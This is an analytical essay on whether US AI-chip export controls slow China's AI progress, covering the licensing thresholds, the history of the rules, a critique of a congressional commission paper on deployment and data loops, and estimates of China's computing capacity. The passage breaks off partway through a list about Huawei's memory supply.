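# Whether chip export controls slow AI progress: model training compared with deployment and data

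## What chip export controls restrict, and the stages of AI development

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, also controls exports of the machines that make such chips and the memory that sits beside them. For most of this period officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement, though not legally a ban, was close to one for chips above the limits.

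Supporters of the controls usually argue that developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train frontier models (the most capable models of their day), so a country short of chips will train fewer of them, and later. In March 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a paper that questioned whether limiting training is enough. The paper argued that Chinese firms also improve AI by putting models to work in factories, logistics and robots and collecting the data, and that chip controls don't address this. Whether the paper is right depends partly on what developers need chips for at each stage of a model's life and on which chips the rules cover.

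### The stages of a model's life

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into a prediction of what comes next. Developers measure compute in arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, and running the finished model takes about two.

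Pre-training comes first. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and code and adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for anyone to work the sum. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

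Hunyuan-Large, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Tencent, reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has pressed for tighter controls. The largest American runs have since used perhaps a hundred times as many. DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months. Chips in a run like this constantly exchange results, so developers gather thousands of them in one place and connect them with very fast links.

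In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This stage used to take little compute compared with pre-training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train V3 and only about 5,000 for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning combined. A year later, it used more than 10 percent as much compute for this stage of V3.2 as for pre-training, and the American developer xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 as being at pre-training scale. Much of that compute is used to generate the attempts, so reinforcement learning is more like running a model than pre-training one.

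Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's records or a manufacturer's inspection photographs. When the data are another model's outputs, developers call it distillation. The compute required scales with the number of tokens, so fine-tuning V3 on 100 million tokens would take about 1/150,000 of the compute used to pre-train it.

Inference means running the trained model. By the rule of thumb, V3 needs 74 billion operations per token, so a top Nvidia chip at peak speed could do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer in less than a tenth of a second, though real systems run well below peak. The total grows with use, and once V3 has generated about 44 trillion tokens for users, three times the number in its training data, inference has used more compute than pre-training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in February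 2024 that inference accounted for 40 percent of the use of the company's chips, up from 10 percent six or seven years earlier. IFP also cites a forecast that by 2026 inference would use 4.5 times as much compute as training.

The last stage is use in a product or a machine. A chatbot runs on a data centre's chips. A robot or a factory camera may run a smaller model on edge hardware, a small computer inside or beside the machine. Each machine uses very little computation. A model with one billion parameters, producing 50 tokens a second continuously, would use about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations in a year. About a million such machines would have to run for a year to match the computation used in V3's pre-training.

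A developer can keep a model's parameters on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. Anyone can download, run and adapt the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V3. Whoever downloads V3 gets the result of those 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at almost no cost, and needs chips only for fine-tuning and inference.

### How the rules decide which chips need a licence

The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprinted the whole entry for restricted chips in February 2025, gives the formula:

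TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already count this way, so in practice the score is the advertised speed times the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed therefore gets the same score at both bit lengths. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Exporters must also use the speed for ordinary dense calculations, not the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for data full of zeros.

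The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each under the TPP limit, and sell them as a set.

A data-centre chip falls in the stricter class if it has either of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

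A lower class covers chips with either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Data-centre chips in the lower class can qualify for an exception that lets the exporter notify the bureau instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside both classes unless they reach 4,800.

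Three Nvidia chips show how this works. The H100 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip in 2023. The H20 is a reduced version for the Chinese market, and the H200 is an H100 with faster and larger memory. Each chip uses a piece of silicon of about 814 square millimetres. The figure for the H20's speed is from IFP, and the other specifications are from Nvidia.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
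|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The H100 and H200 score more than three times the 4,800 limit. The H20 falls just short of both tests for the lower class. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 required by the first test. It passes the 1,600 required by the second, but its density of 2.9 is below the required 3.2. Nvidia released the chip after the bureau had published the thresholds, so these narrow margins are unlikely to be a coincidence.

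Neither measure includes the table's last column. Pre-training depends mostly on arithmetic, which an H20 does at about 15 percent of an H100's speed. Generating an answer token by token depends much more on how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis estimate that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, a figure IFP relies on.

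A chip below every threshold can still need a licence because of where it is going. A separate rule covers exports for a "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system with 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at 32 bits, or 100 at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach 200 petaflops and fit in about 15,000 cubic feet. The calculation uses the chip's speed in TF32, a shortened format that Nvidia offers for 32-bit work. At the H20's full 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations a second, it would take about 4,500 chips. Chinese companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025, far more than either figure.

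### The rules from October 2022 to the H200 licences

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. The bureau said the rule was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. It named AI and supercomputers as the means to these ends, citing uses such as military planning, electronic warfare and missile design. It also wrote that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell which items serve civilian purposes and which serve military ones. That helps explain why the rule restricts types of chips, not only sales to military buyers.

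The 2022 rule restricted chips that both scored 4,800 or more on a measure calculated much like today's TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In March 2023, Nvidia responded by announcing the H800, an H100 with slower links. The H800 remained on legal sale for about seven months, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with its second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the transfer-rate criterion with the thresholds on TPP and density. On October 23 the government told Nvidia to stop H800 exports immediately. The declared purpose was still military, but the bureau now wrote about training directly, saying that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. It also wrote that China wanted the chips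 for the "development and deployment" of such models. Deployment was therefore part of the official concern by 2023, whether or not the thresholds restricted it.

In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public questions that focus much more on training. It asked how to narrow the thresholds to chips that raise concerns for training large-scale AI systems. It also raised the possibility of exempting chips with built-in limits on communication. In its example, up to 256 processors could exchange data freely with each other but only at 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the group, which would allow small and medium training runs but prevent the largest.

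In December 2024 the bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. It said the new rules were meant to restrict China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors for military applications. The controls cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the package or stack. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt if the product's main function is processing, so the H20, which contains a lot of this memory, stayed on sale. The plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and IFP reports that the Chinese company Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

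The Biden administration issued the most ambitious version of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it put controls on model weights for the first time, though only those of certain closed-weight models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that began to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

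Policy on the H20 changed direction more than once in 2025. On April 9, NPR reported that the administration had backed off a planned crackdown on the chip. Within days, Nvidia disclosed that the government had effectively halted exports under the supercomputer rule rather than a new threshold. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant export licences. The government granted them in August, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. The administration's public reasoning had also changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

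The H200, a much more powerful chip, followed the same path. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a publisher of law-firm briefings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The H200 still needs a licence because its TPP has not changed, but officials now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, falls just within both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both. The H100 is well within them, and the policy also covers chips less advanced than the H200.

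Exports to China must meet several conditions. The total TPP of the chips an exporter sends there may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers. Exports may not delay American orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this last condition is hard to reconcile with releasing an open-weight model, though the text has no provision on open release.

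The Bureau of Industry and Security now said it aimed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI and to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. These aims are looser than denying China the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

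The US approved far more chips for export to China than were delivered. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, shipments also needed approval from China's government, which allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August under its own import licences. The US is thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*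 (2026).

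## The argument that controls reach training but not deployment and data

In *Two Loops*, the Commission paper that questioned the focus on training, senior policy analyst Ngor Luong (2026) argues that China gains from two feedback loops, one digital and one physical, and that US export controls mostly affect the digital one. The Commission posted the paper on March 23 as staff research, with a notice that commissioners do not necessarily endorse it. The paper combines published figures on AI models with an account of how Chinese industry could turn the use of AI into better AI, but has no new measurements from factories or robots. The Commission has since returned to both subjects in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (USCC, 2026), which has one chapter on how China turns data into assets and another on China's attempt to control AI production from chips to model weights.

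Luong starts by contrasting American and Chinese strategies. The leading American labs have put their money into ever larger training runs, and mostly keep the weights private to protect what they learned. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, and the Chinese government pushes companies to use AI throughout the economy. A country could trail on benchmarks and still gain a great deal from AI if its companies use models in more places and learn from using them.

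### Sharing models

The digital loop begins when a company pre-trains a base model and publishes the weights. Other developers download the model, fine-tune it and often publish the result. The next developer can start from that version, and the company behind the base model can see which changes worked. By the end of 2025 developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Luong thinks this helps China because labs can improve each other's models without paying for pre-training again, smaller companies can adapt a strong model to a narrow task, and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax can use a popular release to attract staff and investors.

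As an example of the saving on pre-training, Luong cites DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made it by training an Alibaba model on the outputs of R1, its own reasoning model, and claims that it can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek didn't have to pre-train a new 32-billion-parameter model, but it had already paid to pre-train V3, from which it developed R1. (Luong's table of Chinese models lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, which is true only of the distilled versions.)

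Tarsier2-Recap-7b is a small model built for a narrow task, describing video clips. *Tarsier2* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built it from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B. ByteDance first trained Qwen2-VL further on 40 million pairs of video and text, then on 150,000 clips that people had annotated in detail, to produce a model called Tarsier2. It then used Tarsier2 to write new captions for videos from public datasets, which yielded 585,000 captioned clips. Finally, it fine-tuned a fresh copy of Alibaba's model on those captions to produce Tarsier2-Recap-7b.

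Alibaba's original model scored 31.2 on DREAM-1K, which tests how accurately and completely a model describes the events in a video clip. The fine-tuned copy scores 40.7, according to ByteDance's *Tarsier Model Card*, compared with 39.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 42.0 for Tarsier2 itself.

Training Tarsier2 also took little compute. Its main training stage covered about 200 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8.3 billion parameters would need about 10²² operations, roughly 1/330 of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. ByteDance ran the job on 128 restricted H100s, and Yuan and colleagues do not say where the chips were. But weaker chips would have been enough. At 40 percent of peak speed, 128 H100s would finish in a little over two days, while the same number of H20s, which were then legal to sell in China, would take about 15.

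Luong reports that Tarsier2-Recap-7b was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, and later cites it as a sign that China's open ecosystem already produces the small, specialised models that industry needs. The model is weak evidence for that claim. ByteDance says it is intended mainly for research, and its download page at another time showed only 1,173 downloads in a month. Its training videos came from public datasets and the internet, including 11 million clips of film and television commentary, and not from products or machines in use.

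### Collecting data from deployment

Luong offers the physical loop as an answer to a possible shortage of data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that leading American companies may exhaust the high-quality public data for language models between 2026 and 2032. After that, Luong expects proprietary data to matter more, and machines at work are one source of it.

In a factory version of this loop, a manufacturer might fine-tune an open vision model on photographs of its own products and use it to spot defects on the production line. Cameras would record every part, and workers or later tests would identify the model's mistakes, which the manufacturer would use to train the next version. If that version made fewer errors, managers would give it harder inspections or more production lines, and these would generate data the manufacturer didn't have before. Luong's closest real case is a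 connected factory in Guangdong that used camera data to improve inspection.

Luong argues that China can run this cycle at a scale no other country can match. It has the largest manufacturing base, many connected sensors, and a government that subsidises adoption and treats data as an economic asset. Two Chinese robotics companies, AgiBot and Fourier, have also published robot training data. Luong counts this in China's favour, though foreign developers can generally use public datasets too.

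### Small models as the link

Luong connects the two loops through small models that developers fine-tune for a single job. Developers start with openly released base models and use the fine-tuned versions in factories, warehouses and robots. Luong relies on an argument by Nvidia researchers that small models can do most of the work in AI agents far more cheaply than large ones. The researchers were writing about software agents, and Luong extends their argument to industry.

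A small model might need little hardware. Alibaba's video model runs on a single chip, and Qwen, the Alibaba team that made it, measured about 16 gigabytes of memory use for a very short input, or about 7 with the parameters compressed. Some gaming cards have that much memory. Long inputs need more, and at about 31,000 tokens even the compressed version needed 35 gigabytes. Small open models are also useful in robotics. Shanghai AI Lab built InternVLA-M1, which controls robots, from an Alibaba model with only 3 billion parameters.

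Luong says the connection runs in both directions, but these examples all show shared models supporting particular uses. It is less clear how those uses would improve the shared models. A manufacturer that keeps its inspection data private can improve its own model, but not the open models that everyone else starts from. If it publishes the data, competitors abroad can use them too. Luong values the data because they are proprietary, so the two loops reinforce each other only if companies share data within China, or publish improved models while holding back the data behind them.

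### Which loop the controls restrict

The paper is ambiguous about what the digital loop is. In the key findings, Luong writes that export controls "primarily target the digital loop" by restricting the chips used for frontier training. In the body, the digital loop is the sharing and adaptation of open models, and one of its main benefits is that labs can make progress "without costly investments in pre-training". If the loop reduces the need for training compute, limiting that compute is an odd way to restrict it.

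Under the second definition, the controls barely affect either loop directly. ByteDance could have made Tarsier2 with chips that were legal in China. But the controls can slow the supply of base models. Someone had to pre-train Qwen2-VL before ByteDance could adapt it. If Chinese labs pre-train fewer or weaker models, everyone who builds on them has less to work with.

Pre-training and sharing are clearer when treated as one training loop, in which developers train models, publish or study them, and build better ones. The controls act on the most compute-intensive part of that loop. The deployment-and-data loop, in which models in use produce data for later models, takes its base models from the training loop. A delay in training could therefore eventually affect deployment, and how much it matters depends on how often factories and robot makers need a new base model. Luong concludes that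 the United States has addressed one loop and not the other, but does not account for this dependence.

Policy since March has continued to focus on compute. The newest control is the November rule against remote use of advanced chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called such use a dangerous loophole. The rule doesn't restrict the open models that Chinese manufacturers already have or the data they collect.

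### The argument as five premises

Luong does not set the argument out formally, but it seems to rest on these claims:

1. Export controls bind frontier training. Testing this takes a comparison of the largest Chinese and American training runs, and some way to separate a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. For 2025, Luong lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of about 33. But four American companies also spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers on one estimate and $98 billion for the country on another. The Commission's November report called China's compute gap considerable and attributed it mainly to the controls, according to 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

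2. Industrial deployment needs little restricted compute. The best evidence would be an inventory of the chips that manufacturers and robot makers use, including those in the data centres where they retrain models. Delays would be informative too. If Chinese manufacturers postponed AI projects when the US halted H20 sales in April 2025, this premise would look weak.

3. Deployment yields data that developers cannot get otherwise. Luong says that neither web scraping nor synthetic data can replace it. To check, a developer could train one copy of a model on data from working machines and another on the same amount of simulated, purchased or staged data. It also matters who else has such data. American and German factories can install cameras, so China's advantage would have to lie in the amount or variety.

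4. Those data improve models enough to matter. This calls for the same base model with and without deployment data, tested on tasks that companies care about. More data may not be enough. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's model on the 585,000 clips with their original captions, its DREAM-1K score rose by 4.0 points but its results on all the other tests fell. With Tarsier2's captions on the same clips, the gain was 8.3 points and most of the other results improved. Factory recordings may likewise be worth little until someone, or some stronger model, labels them well.

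5. The deployment-and-data loop can run without new frontier base models. The way to find out is to change the base model and the data separately. Yuan and colleagues did this for video. Moving from an older base model to Qwen2-VL raised the DREAM-1K score by 3.8 points, and expanding the training data from 13 million to 40 million samples added another 2.4. On questions about long videos, the new base model added 11.3 points and the extra data 6.5.

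The last result is a problem for Luong's argument, because the new base model contributed more than the extra data on all six measures that Yuan and colleagues report. They changed the base model first, though, and the contributions might have differed if they had added the data first. Qwen2-VL-7B was also a small model rather than a frontier one, so its importance does not show that industry needs the largest training runs. It does suggest that developers who adapt existing models depend on somebody continuing to pre-train better ones. Luong's account of robotics supports this too. The paper cites researchers at Tsinghua University who describe language models as the part of a robot's software that interprets its surroundings and breaks tasks into steps, so a better language model should make a better robot.

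Luong draws a cautious conclusion and a stronger one that requires more of the premises. The cautious conclusion is that successful controls on training compute "may not prevent" China from building advantages in its physical economy. This would follow if manufacturers can deploy useful models on the hardware they have. The stronger conclusion, that the advantage could compound "independently of the frontier model race", also requires all of the last three premises.

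### What Luong concedes

Luong accepts that the controls limit China's ability to match American training runs, and that the best American models remain ahead. Luong also reports that China's success with open models has not clearly led to success with applications. American models received 93 percent of global visits to language-model websites in August 2025, according to RAND figures that Luong cites, and measured adoption is higher in the United States than in China.

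China's data are a weakness as well as a strength. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, censors delete webpages, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Fragmentation matters for the physical loop because data from many factories do not form one large dataset if each factory records different things in a different format.

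Luong also admits that there is no good way yet to measure how companies use AI. Counts of website visits miss models inside factories and business software, and the available surveys cover China poorly. Luong can count downloads and derivatives for the digital loop, but relies mainly on descriptions of infrastructure, government plans and individual cases for the physical loop. So the part of the argument that is most critical of US policy has the least measurement behind it.

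### Similar views by other routes

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also thinks a focus on frontier training misses much of what China is doing, but Chan's argument does not rely on a data loop. In testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) described China as running "several different AI races". One is for efficiency, with Chinese labs trying to get more from each chip by activating only part of a model for each token or storing its parameters less precisely. Another is for adoption, through free and cheap models. A third is to put AI into physical products such as cars, drones and robots. China is also trying to make nearly all of its own chips and chipmaking equipment.

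Chan says export controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get, and that Chinese labs have focused more on efficiency than American ones, largely out of necessity. The controls have also pushed the Chinese government and companies to build a domestic chip industry faster, which could weaken the controls later. Chan calls the controls "only partial solutions" and would keep them while shifting attention to other parts of AI policy.

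Chan's evidence on robots only partly supports Luong. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan expects American companies to struggle to match Chinese production. But Chan also says American companies make the best robot models, and that Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving. So a larger manufacturing base has not yet produced better software. Local governments in China have also helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate training data. They would have less reason to do this if robots already at work produced enough data.

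The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis published a third version of the argument in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin judges that the controls create real difficulties, but that Chinese labs have worked around them by training abroad, linking weaker chips into large systems and writing more efficient software. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

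Graylin calls data the most underrated difference between the two countries and uses health records as the example. One Chinese firm described free access to data on about 300 million patients a year, with more than 4,000 types of test. If that is accurate, chip controls can't take that access away. But this is one company's description, and hospitals collect such records whether or not they use AI, so the data advantage doesn't necessarily come from a loop in which using AI generates data that improves it.

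Graylin nearly contradicts Luong on robots. Graylin sees China's lead in hardware and supply chains as durable, but says software and training, "the layer most exposed to compute restrictions", are holding its robots back. If so, the controls do reach the physical economy, through the models that would make the robots useful. Ran Guo, another contributor to the same publication, found a different obstacle in data sharing. Chinese cities are testing secure facilities where companies can train models on each other's data without seeing the originals, but companies are reluctant to put their most important data in them.

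### Whether openness is a choice or a response to scarcity

Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". Some evidence supports each. China's 2017 plan for AI already promoted open-source platforms, five years before the first chip rule, and the government backed a Linux-based alternative to Microsoft Windows in the early 2000s. But Luong also describes the government as looking for a way to spread AI widely while short of compute, and Chan lists limited chips and capital alongside Beijing's priorities.

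The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report in November, called open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". Graylin's contacts at Chinese labs gave a more commercial explanation and said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection, traces the policy to the American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, which would make it a response to earlier restrictions. These accounts may all be partly right, since a government can promote openness for one reason while a company publishes a model for another.

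Labs' reasons for sharing their models affect what the controls can achieve. If labs share because they are short of chips, tighter controls could encourage more sharing, and labs with plenty of compute might keep their best models to themselves. If the reasons are mainly political or commercial, changing the supply of chips would affect sharing less. The sharing could also stop for reasons unrelated to American policy. As Graylin and colleagues note, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models.

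## How much computing power Chinese developers can still obtain

Export controls can slow training only if they leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have. Nobody publishes how much compute those developers have in total, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, court documents, trade data and press reports.

They usually count in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides the total by where the chips come from:

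| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, also came to about 2.8 million, though its author warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A Chinese government speech from March 2026, which a reader brought to ChinaTalk's attention, gave a rough official figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the country's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million in the first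 three rows of the table.

A later estimate is much higher. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026), an article for the Russian site ServerNews, reports that in October 2026 IFP put the total at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from American-designed chips. IFP and ChinaTalk both count about a million rented H100e, so the difference between their totals is in the chips that Chinese companies hold themselves. Huawei's output for all of 2026 would cover only about half of that difference, and some of the rest probably comes from different methods.

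### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A count of chips can be badly misleading. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a flagship chip due in the last quarter of 2026, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100e

A million of these chips would count as about half a million H100s. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so the 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk estimates China bought are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s.

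The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) counts only arithmetic speed. By memory speed, the same H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, so they were a modest purchase for pre-training but a very large one for answering users' questions. The conversion also misses differences between Huawei's chips. The 950DT and the 950PR, which is cheaper to supply, contain the same processor and both count as 0.51 H100e, but the 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR at 1.6. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing the answer.

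The links between chips differ too. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, at about 400 gigabytes a second each, and one planned for late 2026 would link up to 8,192. But in the larger system, data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI considers the company most competitive in large systems, but adds that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to judge them.

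A chip's speed also depends on its software. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably lose more of their theoretical speed. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. The 904,000 H100e in the first row of the table therefore probably overstates how much computing power Chinese-made chips provide for training.

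### Legal imports, old and new

Measured by arithmetic speed, about half of China's legal imports are H20s bought before the April 2025 halt. Nearly all the rest are A100s, A800s and H800s bought before the rules tightened in October 2023. (The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and the A800 is an A100 with slower links.) New rules don't remove chips that China already has, which is one reason the controls work slowly. DeepSeek, for example, could keep using its H800s after the government stopped further sales. But the stock of these chips no longer grows, and ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't subtract those that have worn out.

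New licensed sales could quickly give Chinese developers much more computing power. By May 2026, the US had approved sales of at least 879,000 chips. If all of them were H200s and all arrived, they would add about as much compute as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Deliveries have been far smaller.

The Chinese government caused part of this shortfall. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, and H200 imports also need its approval. The part of the shortfall that results from Beijing's import policy isn't evidence that American controls work.

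Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of a market of about two million, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary of IDC market research by the investment firm AdValorem. The summary does not break down the shipments by model, but most were presumably chips weaker than the H200, since H200 deliveries had barely begun by mid-July. The total is therefore a poor measure of compute for training. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the same period, 86 percent more than a year earlier.

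### What limits Chinese production

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with about a seventh of the performance per chip (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also estimated 4 percent, even with the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would produce two million chips in 2026.

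ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million chips from nine other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, but these chips have only about as much computing power as 204,000 H100s.

SMIC, the foundry that makes chips for Huawei, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

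Yield, the share of chips that work, is another. A wafer has defects scattered across it, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. If defects occur at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would. This probably explains why Huawei's Ascend 950 has smaller processor dies (pieces of silicon) than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies measure only about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the share of dies that work from about 18 to 35 percent. Each wafer would also hold about 1.7 times as many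 dies, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer, but each chip would have less silicon for arithmetic.

For now, though, the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips shows how little of the best memory China can make:

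- 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can produce in quantity
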